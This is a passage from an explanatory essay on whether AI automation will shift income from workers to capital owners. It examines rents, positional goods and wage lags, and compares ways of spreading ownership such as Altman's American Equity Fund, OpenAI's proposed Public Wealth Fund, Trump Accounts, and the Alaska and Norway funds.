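2. AI and robots will remove that limit. Extra machines will stay useful without extra workers, and nearly all income will go to whoever owns the machines.
3. Most people own little capital. The richest 1% of Americans hold 54% of the public company shares that households own, and the poorer half hold 1%. Many people's main asset is a house, which contributes nothing to an automated economy.
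4. The rich will keep saving more and earning higher returns, partly because small investors cannot easily buy into private companies. Those companies' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%.
5. Wars, spendthrift heirs and governments will not break up the largest fortunes.

If all five hold, inequality grows without limit. Trammell and Patel conclude that a steeply progressive worldwide tax on capital would be essentially the only way to prevent this. But their conclusion is about shares of income, and they later added that wages might still be very high in absolute terms.

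Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, argues that the second premise requires much more than machines that easily replace workers. If the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is above one, adding capital raises capital owners' share of income, but that share can stop rising at 60% or 80%. Labour's share falls to zero only if machines are a perfect substitute for people in every task or capital keeps growing forever.

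Capital grows forever only if one more machine is always worth building. If AI equipment loses 30% of its value each year because better models replace it, and savers want a 3% return, each new machine has to earn 33% a year, however many already exist. The rapid progress that helps AI replace workers also makes equipment obsolete sooner, which raises the return each new machine has to earn. Albrecht adds that as long as labour still matters, a tax on capital could hurt workers by reducing investment and therefore wages.

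This is a good reply to the claim that labour's share will reach zero, but it is much less reassuring about living standards, which depend on output as well as on labour's share. If labour's share falls from 60% to 10% while output grows tenfold, total pay rises by two-thirds. Even then, most of that pay could go to a small group whose skills remain scarce.

### Would plenty be enough?

Ben Thompson, who writes the technology and business newsletter Stratechery, doubts that inequality would matter much if AI could do everything. In *AI and the Human Condition*, he argues that everyone could then have everything, and owning the robots may not matter. But the ability to produce enough for everyone does not give everyone the means to buy it. Thompson expects ideas about property to change considerably with such abundance, which could solve the problem, but through redistribution rather than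 low prices.

He also argues that people will still want work done by humans. In 1810, 81% of Americans worked in agriculture. Two centuries later about 1% did, and the rest of the workforce had moved into jobs that nobody in 1810 could have imagined. He expects human art, company and entertainment to keep their value because a person made them.

There is some experimental evidence that people will pay more for something because a person made it. On Patel's podcast in June 2026, Alex Imas, an economist at Google DeepMind, described an experiment in which people bid real money for an art print. They offered much more for a unique print if a person had made it than if AI had. The human print lost much of its value when there were 500 copies, but the number of copies didn't affect the value of the AI print. Imas thinks people may pay for a human in many ordinary jobs, such as a doctor who explains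 an AI's diagnosis, but he stresses that economists have hardly any data on how much people would pay.

Trammell, also a guest, is less hopeful. He imagined a Mongolian long ago predicting that once machines had supplied all the horses, yurts and yogurt anyone could want, people would spend the rest of their money on singers. Instead, people found thousands of new things to buy, and singers still get a tiny share of spending. Human services also need customers with money. If a musician and a masseur pay each other but both buy food and electricity from automated companies, their money runs out unless the companies' owners spend enough on people like them.

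Zvi thinks that absolute living standards matter more than rank. He would happily accept a thousand times his present wealth and an end to ageing, even if other people owned galaxies. He does not expect markets alone to give people without capital such a life, but he thinks a very small tax could do so in a world that rich. He accepts that Trammell and Patel's conclusion follows from their premises, but points out that they also assume humans stay in control, property rights last, and AI systems do not come to own the capital. He thinks these assumptions are much less likely to hold than the economic ones.

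### Why rent could absorb part of the savings

Americans spend about a third of their budgets on housing, including utilities, and poorer households spend around 40%. About half of renting households spend more than 30% of their income on rent and utilities, and about a quarter spend more than half. Housing therefore takes up more of most budgets than healthcare, education and energy together, and Altman doubts that AI will make housing cheaper soon.

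Cheaper essentials could even raise rents. When families spend less on medical and electricity bills, some use the savings to compete for better homes. If builders cannot add homes where people want to live, landlords charge more for the same ones. This extra income is a scarcity rent, which people earn by owning something whose supply cannot easily grow. A simple formula shows how much of the savings it could take:

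*percentage rise in rent = percentage gain in income × income response ÷ (price response + supply response)*

The income response is the percentage increase in the amount of housing people want when their income rises by 1%. The price response is the percentage decrease in the amount they want when rents rise by 1%, and the supply response is the percentage increase in the number of homes for the same rise in rents.

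Housing demand typically changes by less than income or rent does. Suppose it rises by two-thirds of a percent when income rises by 1%, and falls by two-thirds of a percent when rent rises by 1%. Cheaper essentials save a household with an income of $4,000 a month $280, or 7%. If the number of homes is fixed, its rent of $1,200 also rises by 7%, or $84, so the landlord gets 30% of the savings. If the number of homes grows by 2% for every 1% rise in rents, the rent rises by only $21.

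So rent is unlikely to absorb the whole gain, but it could take a substantial part. Rent also rises for people who gained nothing, because if half of a city's workers get raises from AI and the other half lose pay, both groups compete for the same homes. About two-thirds of American households own their homes and would mostly benefit from higher home prices, so the loss would fall mainly on renters, who are poorer on average.

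Studies of housing subsidies show that landlords can capture much of the extra money tenants receive. Gabrielle Fack found that when France extended its housing benefit in the 1990s, each extra euro of benefit raised tenants' rents by about 78 cents. This is an extreme case because tenants had to rent to get the benefit, whereas they can spend savings on electricity however they like. Katharina Knoll, Moritz Schularick and Thomas Steger found that real house prices in 14 rich countries roughly tripled after the Second World War, and that rising land prices accounted for about 80% of the increase.

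### Is land scarce, or permission to build?

Edward Glaeser, Joseph Gyourko and Raven Saks found in 2005 that flats in Manhattan sold for about twice what they cost to build. A developer can add a floor to a new tower without buying more land, so a shortage of land cannot explain the gap. The researchers blamed restrictions on building. When Auckland, New Zealand, allowed denser housing across most of its suburbs in 2016, construction boomed. Ryan Greenaway-McGrevy estimated that six years later, rents for family homes were more than a quarter lower than they would have been without the change.

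In late 2025 rents were rising by around 5% a year in San Francisco, home to OpenAI and Anthropic, and falling by a similar amount in Austin, Texas, another technology centre. Both cities had attracted highly paid workers, but Austin had built several times as many homes for its size. Ezra Klein and Derek Thompson's book *Abundance*, discussed in the Conversations with Tyler episode *Ezra Klein on the Abundance Agenda (Ep. 236)*, argues for building more housing, infrastructure and clean energy.

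Economists disagree about whether building rules explain why some cities became so expensive. Schuyler Louie, John Mondragon and Johannes Wieland found in 2025 that when incomes grew, house prices and the number of homes rose about as much in American cities with strict limits on supply as in those with loose limits. Their result casts doubt on the usual measures of those limits but supports the idea that higher incomes push up housing costs. The evidence from Auckland is more useful for policy because it comes from a change to one city's rules. Looser rules would probably let renters keep more of what they save on other essentials, though the number of homes near a city's centre would still be limited.

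Trammell and Patel think it will probably be a long time before landowners receive much of the gains from AI. Owners of natural resources, excluding urban land, receive about 5% of the world's income, and the price of a typical American house would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana. City land is valuable because it is close to other people, but Trammell and Patel expect that closeness to matter less as AI takes over work. It could, since fewer people would need to live near an office. But when millions of Americans began working from home in 2020, many wanted more space, and Mondragon and Wieland estimate that remote work caused more than half of the rise in American house prices over the next two years.

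### Goods that depend on rank

Looser building rules can make homes cheaper, but they cannot give everyone the best view in the city. In *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), the economist Fred Hirsch called goods like that view positional goods, and compared competing for them to a crowd in which everyone stands on tiptoe and nobody sees better. If everyone's purchasing power rises by 10%, people bid more for these goods, and the same people get them.

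Some things stay scarce even when essentials get cheaper, such as places at selective universities and front-row concert seats. Candelon, Andres and Manchon (2026) note in *AI doesn’t end scarcity. It relocates it* that a record 159 million people attended events by the concert company Live Nation in 2025, and that the price of live experiences kept rising while AI made digital content nearly free. Bigger venues can admit more people, but only some of them can sit at the front.

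Housing is also partly positional. Sandra Black compared homes on opposite sides of school boundaries in the suburbs of Boston and found that parents paid about 2.5% more for a home whose local school had test scores 5% higher. If free AI tutors and cheaper healthcare leave every family with more money, some families will spend it competing for homes near the same schools.

Thompson believes people's happiness depends more on how they compare with others than on what they have, and that social media has made this worse by showing everyone how the rich live. In a 1998 survey by Sara Solnick and David Hemenway, about half of respondents said they would rather earn $50,000 while others earned $25,000 than earn $100,000 while others earned $200,000. Far fewer would accept less holiday time in order to have more than others. The choices were imaginary, so the survey is only weak evidence that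 rank matters more for some goods than for others.

Rank matters partly because of envy, but also because people need certain goods to take part in society. Adam Smith observed in 1776 that a linen shirt was not necessary for life, but that a British labourer would be ashamed to appear in public without one. Today, many employers, banks and schools expect people to have a smartphone. People need more of these goods as a society gets richer, so someone whose income stands still can fall behind even if the old essentials become very cheap.

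### Pay can fall years before prices do

An employer can dismiss someone in a day, but lower costs may take years to reach buyers through insurance premiums, electricity bills and new competitors. Suppose the worker with $4,000 a month loses $520 a month, and the prices of healthcare, education and energy then fall by 20% at the end of each year. The worker is $6,240 short in the first year and about $21,000 short over five years, even though the three essentials end up two-thirds cheaper. More than a third of American adults say they could not cover an unexpected $400 expense with cash or its equivalent, and most states pay unemployment benefits for at most 26 weeks.

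Falling wages make debts harder to repay, even if prices fall too, because mortgage, car and student loan payments usually stay the same in dollars. A borrower who earns $4,000 a month and owes $1,000 a month in loan payments spends a quarter of their pay on debt. If their pay drops to $2,000, they spend half.

Economists have argued about this for two centuries. Imas recalled on Patel's podcast that David Ricardo first expected industrial machinery to benefit everyone by lowering prices, but later feared that it would leave workers without jobs. Machines took over most of the jobs Ricardo knew, but people spent the money they saved from lower prices on other things, which created new work. In 2026 the share of Americans of prime working age who had jobs was close to its record high.

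For many workers in Ricardo's time, though, the new jobs came too late. Robert Allen estimates that British output per worker rose 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose only 12%. Power looms made cloth much cheaper, but handloom weavers' earnings fell by more than half in the early nineteenth century. Cheaper cloth helped them little because they spent most of their money on food and rent.

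A less severe case is that of American telephone operators, whom automatic exchanges replaced city by city over several decades. James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross found that young women entering the labour market soon found other jobs. But women who were already operators when their city switched were less likely to be working ten years later, and those who did work were more likely to have lower-paid jobs.

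Slow change can also leave governments with less reason to act. Imas pointed out that unemployment rising by two or three percentage points within months would be a national emergency, and that governments spent quickly when COVID-19 caused one. If people instead move into worse jobs over 20 years, governments may never be forced to respond. Patel also raised the possibility that AI will replace many workers but create too little new wealth to compensate them easily, which the researcher Molly Kinder calls the "messy middle".

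Trammell thought it unlikely that AI would lower wages while adding little to output, because AI good enough to replace so many people would probably make the economy grow fast. Wages could fall without much growth only if AI cost slightly less than the workers it replaced. But Korinek and colleagues get a similar result from assumptions within the range of their scenarios. They assume that AI improves only moderately, nearly always replaces people instead of helping them, and creates no new tasks, while businesses add capital slowly. GDP in 2030 is then 7.2% higher than without AI, but total pay is lower, and keeping cognitive workers' income at its old level would take 84% of the extra output.

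## What would wider ownership add?

When income moves from workers to the owners of capital, a household falls behind unless it owns enough capital. Suppose a household earns $60,000 from work and $40,000 from assets, the same split as the American economy. In the Anthropic Institute's most extreme scenario, total pay hardly changes and income from capital rises by 81%, so this household gains $32,400, or 32%. A household with $60,000 from work and $1,000 from assets gains $810, or 1.3%.

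The British economist James Meade feared that automation would make a few owners very rich while lowering everyone else's pay and leaving many of them to work as servants. In *Efficiency, Equality and the Ownership of Property* (1964), he called this a "Brave New Capitalists' Paradise". Trade unions could push wages back up, but employers would then hire fewer people. A welfare state could tax the rich to support the poor, but very high tax rates would discourage work and enterprise. Meade therefore wanted to spread ownership of property more widely, by taxing large inheritances and helping people with little wealth to save. He also wanted the state to own part of the country's assets and pay the income to citizens as a "social dividend".

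Meade valued property for more than the income it brings. Someone with savings can turn down a bad job or wait for a better one, but cheaper electricity gives a worker much less of that freedom.

### Who owns American companies now

In the second quarter of 2026, the richest 1% of American households held 50.9% of company and mutual fund shares, and the poorer half held 0.6%, according to International Business Times' *Wall Street Is Trading Near Record Highs* (2026). *The Richest 1% of Americans Own 88 Times More Stock* (Duprey, 2026) puts these holdings at $32.9 trillion and $374 billion, including shares in private corporations. These figures imply a total of about $65 trillion for all households.

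Divided equally among 134 million households, that would be around $480,000 each. The average household in the poorer half has about $5,600, which would bring in roughly $220 a year at a 4% return. The typical full-time worker earns about $65,000 a year, and replacing that income at the same return would take $1.6 million.

Households between the middle and the top tenth also own relatively few shares. They held 11.6% of the total in early 2026, down from 17.2% in 1989 and a peak of 21.2% in 2002, according to the Federal Reserve's *Share of Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares*. The Federal Reserve surveys families only every three years and estimates the quarters in between, so small changes mean little. For example, in June 2026 it put the poorer half's share at 1.1% for the first quarter, but the lower figure for the second quarter does not show that these households sold half their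 shares.

Beren (2026), in *Fewer Families Own Stocks Directly, 19.0% in 2025*, reports that 56% of families owned shares in 2025, counting funds and retirement accounts, but only 19% directly owned shares in individual companies. Among these direct owners, the median holding was $30,000, but the average was $524,300 because a few families had very large holdings.

### Altman's American Equity Fund

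The American Equity Fund, which Altman proposed in *Moore's Law for Everything*, would change these figures quickly. Each year, companies above a certain size would give the fund new shares worth 2.5% of their market value, and landowners would give it cash worth 2.5% of their land's value. Every adult citizen would receive an equal part of the shares and the cash.

Altman started from companies worth $50 trillion and private land worth $30 trillion. He assumed that both would double in value within a decade, that the tax would then lower their value by 15%, and that 250 million adults would share the proceeds. The table repeats his calculation and shows what the fund would pay without the growth he assumed and with today's values.

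| | 2021 values | Today's values | Altman's assumptions for 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | $50 trillion | $65 trillion | $100 trillion |
| Land | $30 trillion | $40 trillion | $60 trillion |
| Both, after a 15% fall | $68 trillion | $89 trillion | $136 trillion |
| Yearly tax at 2.5% | $1.7 trillion | $2.2 trillion | $3.4 trillion |
| Payment per adult | $6,800 | $8,900 | $13,600 |

The last figure is close to the $13,500 in the essay. Today's values are rough. The $65 trillion is the value of household holdings, so it excludes most shares owned by pension funds and foreign investors but includes some bonds and foreign shares inside mutual funds. The $40 trillion is based on the assumption that land prices have risen about as much as house prices since 2021.

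A couple would get $17,800 a year from the fund at today's values, nearly four times what a middle-income household would save if healthcare, education and energy all halved in price. The payments would total about 7% of GDP, not far below the 9% that Korinek and colleagues thought would protect office workers in their extreme scenario, though the fund would pay everyone, not just people who lost income.

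### How much would the tax lower share prices?

Altman's 15% is probably too low for a tax that investors expect to last. A standard formula gives the value of a share whose payout grows steadily:

*value = yearly payout ÷ (required return − growth rate + tax rate)*

Suppose a share pays $4 a year, investors want an 8% return, and they expect the payout to grow by 4% a year. Without the tax, the share is worth $4 ÷ 0.04, or $100. With an annual tax of 2.5% of its value, it is worth $4 ÷ 0.065, or about $62. The price falls by 38%, and the same arithmetic applies to land with a similar return. At today's values, the payment per adult would be about $6,500 instead of $8,900.

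Such a fall would leave the factories and land intact, so the country would be no poorer on the day of the announcement. Whoever owned the assets that day would bear the loss, including people who had saved for retirement. Later buyers would pay the lower price and earn the normal return. Altman suggested reaching the full rate only after GDP had grown by 50%, which would take a little over eight years if the economy grew by 5% a year in dollar terms. This would give owners time to adjust, but share prices would start to fall as soon as investors expected the tax.

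### Valuing companies, and keeping them in the country

William Gale, a tax economist at the Brookings Institution, discussed the proposal with Altman at a seminar run by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. In GovAI's transcript, *Sam Altman and Bill Gale on Taxation Solutions for Advanced AI* (2022), Gale said he loved the idea of making everybody an owner but worried about administering the tax. Governments struggle to value things that nobody has recently sold, and if they tax only companies and land, people may put their money into gold, art and yachts.

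Altman answered that a boat does not grow in value, so buying one will not make its owner steadily richer. He also preferred taxing companies to taxing people, because anyone can look up a listed company's share price. The evidence on personal wealth taxes supports that choice. In Switzerland, Marius Brülhart and colleagues found that when a canton cut its wealth tax by one percentage point, residents' reported wealth rose by about 43% within six years. Much of that rise came from changes in what people declared rather than from extra saving.

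Private companies are harder to value because they have no daily share price. Altman would let those with more than $1 billion in yearly revenue build up a tax debt in shares until they listed, and make them pay in cash if they stayed private for too long. Someone would still have to decide what each company was worth. For land, he suggested relying on local assessments and revaluing a whole district if sale prices there were far from the assessed values.

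A company could also move its headquarters abroad. Altman's answer was a test based on the share of its revenue that comes from the United States. If the tax covered only that share, a company worth $1 trillion with 40% of its sales in America would owe $10 billion a year wherever it was based. Gale thought the international problems could be solved, because the United States already taxes foreign companies on what they earn there. But large American companies make around 40% of their sales abroad, so taxing only the American share would collect much less from them, and taxing foreign companies would only partly make up for it.

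### Would companies invest less?

Altman thought a bigger problem was that companies would pay money out to shareholders instead of investing it. If a company keeps $1 billion and invests it well enough to raise the company's value by $1 billion, it owes an extra $25 million in tax every year. Over ten years the tax takes about 22% of that increase. If the company pays the $1 billion out as a dividend, the money leaves the tax base, at least until a shareholder uses it to buy other shares or land.

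Less investment could mean fewer machines, less competition and higher prices, which would undo some of the benefit for buyers. The land tax avoids this problem because it doesn't reduce the supply of land. In Altman's calculation, land provides three-eighths of the payment. A fund that taxed land more and companies less would raise money with less harm to investment, but homeowners would pay more. A retired couple living on land worth $300,000 would owe $7,500 a year in cash. At today's values, they would get back $6,800 in cash from the land tax. The rest of their payment would come in shares, which they might have to sell to cover the difference.

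Citizens would be free to sell their shares, and poorer people would often need to. In 1992 Russia gave every citizen a voucher for shares in state companies, but many people sold theirs cheaply, and managers and a few investors ended up with most of the companies. Altman's fund would be less vulnerable to this, because it would hand out new shares every year and he would forbid people to sell or borrow against future payments. Gale thought that giving people shares instead of cash would make little difference at first, but that more families would build up wealth over 10 or 20 years because people would be more likely to save shares than cash.

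### Other ways to spread ownership

Governments and companies have tried or proposed several other designs, and most would pay much less than Altman's fund or take much longer.

| | Who owns the assets | Who pays in | What people get, and when |
|---|---|---|---|
| American Equity Fund (proposal) | Each adult | Companies and landowners | Shares and cash every year |
| OpenAI's Public Wealth Fund (proposal) | A public fund | Undecided, perhaps AI companies | Possibly a share of returns |
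| Trump Accounts (US) | Each child | Government, families, employers and donors | Savings they can use from 18 |
| Employee ownership | A company's staff | Usually the company | Mostly a sum when they leave or retire |
| Alaska Permanent Fund | The state | Oil and mining royalties | Cash every year |
| Norway's oil fund | The state | Government oil and gas income | Public services every year |

### The Public Wealth Fund

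In April 2026 OpenAI proposed a national fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth. The fund would hold a mix of long-term assets in AI companies and in firms that use AI, and could pay its returns directly to citizens. Gardels, in *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*, praised the plan as more comprehensive than anything politicians had offered, but noted that it did not specify where the money would come from. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls its ideas "early and exploratory". According to The Decoder, the company also suggested higher capital gains taxes for top earners and corporate taxes on AI earnings. Either could help pay for the fund.

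By June, President Trump was talking about AI companies giving "pieces" to the public. *Should Americans get an equity stake in AI?* (Nolan, 2026) describes that plan as voluntary and reports that some in the industry expect donations of 1% to 5% of a company's shares. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a compulsory transfer of 50%, with votes and board seats.

How much each person would receive depends on the size of the stake and the value of the companies. OpenAI was worth about $850 billion at the time, so 5% of it would come to $170 per American adult. If the fund paid out 4% a year, each adult would get $6.80 a year. If all the AI companies involved were worth $5 trillion, then at the same payout rate a 5% stake would pay each adult $40 a year, and a 50% stake would pay $400 if taking half of the companies did not reduce their value. The donated 5% would also pay $400 if the companies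 later became ten times as valuable. A small stake only in AI companies would therefore pay much only if they grew extraordinarily, while Altman's earlier plan would draw on every large company and on land.

Fortune (2026) reported that critics called OpenAI's proposals a cover for "regulatory nihilism". Their suspicion is reasonable, because a promise to share future wealth costs a company little today and could make politicians less eager to restrict it. But a public fund could still be a good idea, whatever the company's motives. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on the dangers of AI, raised more practical objections. He told Nolan that neither the voluntary plan nor Sanders's bill had resolved who would run the fund, whether it would vote its shares, or how the money would reach households.

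A stake can also carry very little power. Under Anthropic's October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public, a single share gives a company owned by Anthropic's founders 50.1% of the votes on most matters. A separate trust elects most of the board. People who buy the shares get a financial interest in Anthropic's success but almost no say in what it builds, how much it charges or whether it pays a dividend. The offering also spreads ownership only to people who have money to invest.

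### Accounts for children

The US government will put $1,000 into a Trump Account for each American child born from 2025 to 2028. The money goes into funds that track the American stock market, and the child can't normally withdraw it before the year they turn 18. Families, employers and others can add up to $5,000 a year combined, and charities can give more. The computer entrepreneur Michael Dell and his wife Susan pledged $250 for each of 25 million older children, mostly in low- or middle-income areas.

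If the funds earn 5% a year after inflation, the government's $1,000 will grow to $2,400 in 18 years. A child whose family adds the full $5,000 every year will have about $143,000, or 60 times as much. Nearly every eligible child will own some shares through the accounts, but most of the wealth will probably belong to children whose parents could already save. A child born in 2025 also gets nothing until 2043, so the account won't help if a parent loses a job in 2028.

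Britain tried something similar for children born between 2002 and 2011, usually paying £250 into a Child Trust Fund. In 2024 the tax authority counted about 670,000 young adults who had not claimed their money, an average of £2,200 each. Many probably did not know they had it. Automatic payments into a bank account would reach more people.

### Employee ownership

About 15 million Americans take part in employee stock ownership plans, in which a trust holds the employer's shares for its staff. These workers gain when their company automates profitably, provided they keep their jobs or leave with their shares. Han Kim and Paige Ouimet found that plans holding less than 5% of a medium-sized company tended to benefit both workers and other shareholders. Larger plans brought smaller benefits on average, partly because companies often set them up to save cash or prevent a takeover.

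These plans are poorly suited to sharing the gains from AI. A nurse or cleaner who owns part of a hospital doesn't thereby own any of the AI companies that supply it, and someone without a job gets no new shares. Employees also risk losing their pay and savings together. When the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, more than half the money in its staff retirement plan was in Enron shares.

### Alaska's dividend

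Alaska has paid its residents a dividend since 1982. The state puts at least a quarter of its mineral royalties, mostly from oil, into the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests them around the world. Nearly everyone who has lived in Alaska for a full year, including children, gets the same amount. The dividend was $3,284 in 2022, including a one-off payment towards energy costs, and $1,000 in 2025.

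Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu compared Alaska with a weighted mix of other states that had followed similar trends before the dividend began. They found no effect on the share of people with jobs. Part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points, perhaps because some people cut their hours while others took new jobs that the extra spending created. Matthew Berman and Random Reamey estimated that the dividend lifted 15,000 to 25,000 Alaskans out of poverty each year. In a later study, Berman found that it reduced the poverty rate among Indigenous people in rural Alaska from 28% to 22% between 2011 and 2015.

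This is good evidence that a small, permanent payment to everyone can reduce poverty without stopping people from working, but weak evidence about a payment of $9,000 or more, which would make it much easier to leave a job.

Alaska's fund is worth more than $80 billion, or about $110,000 per resident, so a dividend of $1,000 is under 1% of each resident's share. The state spends most of the money it takes from the fund on public services. It set dividends by a formula until 2015. After oil revenue fell, the governor halved the 2016 payment, and politicians have argued about the amount every year since. A national fund of the same size per person would need about $37 trillion, more than half the value of all shares that American households own. Alaska also taxed a resource that cannot move. Nolan points out that a fund holding shares in loss-making AI companies would be very different.

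### Norway's fund

Norway's government saves its oil and gas income in a fund worth more than $2 trillion, or over $350,000 per person. The fund owns about 1.5% of all the shares in the world's listed companies. Each year, the government can spend the fund's expected return, which it estimates at 3% after inflation. That would be around $11,000 per person. The money helps pay for hospitals, schools and pensions rather than going to Norwegians as a dividend.

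The fund invests only abroad, so Norway benefits from the success of American AI companies without having any of its own. Other countries could copy this if they raised the money to invest. A European government may struggle to tax a foreign AI company, but it can buy the company's shares. It would gain little, though, if it bought after share prices had already risen to reflect AI's future profits. Poorer countries have much less to invest. When someone at the GovAI seminar asked about them, Altman said that the world would eventually need a global solution.

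### Is owning shares better than taxing profits?

The US federal government already takes 21% of company profits in tax, which makes it financially rather like a silent partner that owns a fifth of every company. If AI moves income from workers to companies, the government could raise that rate and pay people the proceeds without owning any shares. Ownership has an advantage where the tax does not apply, as with foreign companies. It also lets people gain from rising share prices at once, even if a company reports no profit for years.

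Taxes can start sooner, and they don't have to fall on companies. Gale told GovAI that combining a tax on consumption with a basic income could be more progressive than the income tax. If the United States put a 10% tax on everything households buy and shared the revenue equally among them, each household would get about $8,200 at 2025 spending levels. The average household in the lowest fifth would pay $3,800 and come out $4,400 ahead, while the average household in the highest fifth would pay about $16,000 and come out $7,800 behind. These figures assume nobody changes what they buy.

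Gale would add a wage subsidy, in which the government tops up low pay. He mentioned giving someone who earns $10 an hour another $20 an hour. A subsidy encourages work and fits a world in which AI lowers wages, but it does nothing for people who cannot find a job at any wage. At the same seminar, the economist Daniel Susskind worried that income received without work, whether from a tax or a fund, might make people less willing to support one another, because they do so partly when they see everyone contributing. Alaska's experience suggests that voters can become very attached to such a payment, though most of the people who receive it also work.

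### Free public services

Governments can also share wealth by giving people services instead of money. In 2017 researchers at University College London proposed "universal basic services" for Britain, which would add free local transport, internet access, and some housing and food to the free healthcare and schooling people already have. They estimated the cost at about 2.3% of GDP.

Gerlinde Verbist, Michael Förster and Maria Vaalavuo measured how much existing services were worth to households in 27 mostly rich countries. Healthcare, education, social housing and care services were equivalent to 76% of disposable income for the poorest fifth and 14% for the richest fifth. The study valued services at what they cost to provide, so it overstates their value if governments run them badly. Even so, these services reach people who own nothing and earn little.

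Each approach leaves the citizen with different risks.

| | Owning shares | Dividend from a public fund | Cash paid from taxes | Free services |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share prices crash | Savings shrink | Payment may shrink | Little direct effect | Little direct effect |
| A new government wants to save money | Hardest to take away | May cut the payment | May cut the payment | May let waiting lists grow |
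| Healthcare becomes dearer | Savings buy less care | Payment buys less care | Payment buys less care | Government pays more |
| Someone becomes seriously ill | May have to sell shares | Gets no more than anyone else | Gets more only if the rules allow it | Gets treatment |

A crash is a real possibility. Shares made up a record 33% of American household wealth at the end of 2025, compared with about 27% at the peak of the internet boom in early 2000, according to Axios' *Stocks drive record share of American wealth* (2026). After the 2000 peak, the main index of American shares lost about half its value in two and a half years. A fund can smooth its payments by spending only a small part of its value each year, as Norway's does, but a family that needs to sell shares to pay the rent cannot wait for prices to recover.

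Free services protect people best against illness and cost disease, because the government has to cover the increase when care becomes more expensive. They also give people the least choice, since someone who can't pay an electricity bill can't exchange free healthcare for cash. Cash is most useful to someone who loses a job next year, because it arrives quickly and pays for whatever that person needs most. Ownership is better suited to a slow, lasting shift of income from wages to profits, if governments start early.

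### How cheap essentials help owners, and when they conflict

A dividend that stays the same in dollars buys more as prices fall. If healthcare, education and energy halved in price, a typical household in the lowest fifth could buy about 9% more with its money, so a payment of $8,900 would be worth $9,700. If all prices fell by 20%, it would be worth about $11,100. The dividend also gives an income to people with no pay, which low prices cannot do.

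But lower prices can reduce profits, and therefore dividends. In the earlier example, a town's only clinic charges $60 for a scan that costs it $20, and makes $1,600 a day from 40 scans. If outsiders own the clinic, residents gain only as patients. They would have paid between $60 and $100 for a scan, or $80 on average, so they gain an average of $20 each, or $800 a day in total.

If the residents own the clinic equally, they also get its $1,600 profit, which brings their total gain to $2,400. If competition instead cuts the price to $20, the clinic makes no profit, but 80 people have scans and gain $40 each on average, a total of $3,200. As a group, the residents are $800 better off with low prices than with ownership, because 40 more people get a scan that is worth more to them than it costs. However, a resident who never needs a scan would prefer the dividend.

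Ownership works best as insurance against weak competition, since shares in a company pay most when competition fails to bring its prices down. At the GovAI seminar, one questioner asked whether fully automated companies in healthy competition would charge for their products at all. If they didn't, a fund that owned them would have little to pay out, but people would also need less money. Altman replied that people would still pay for status and for beautifully engineered things.

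A government that owned half the AI industry, as Sanders proposes, would have a reason to protect the industry's profits. It might hesitate to break up a monopoly or to allow free models that undercut the companies it owned. A fund that invests across the whole economy has less of this problem, because cheaper AI lowers the profits of the companies that sell it but can raise the profits of those that buy it. Norway's fund largely avoids the conflict by investing only in other countries.

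Taxing land for the fund adds another kind of protection, because cheaper essentials can push up rents. In the earlier example with a fixed number of homes, a household saved $280 a month on essentials, but $84 of that went to its landlord in higher rent. If the land earned 4% a year before Altman's tax, the tax would move about 38% of the extra rent, or about $32, into the fund, which would divide it among all adults, including renters.
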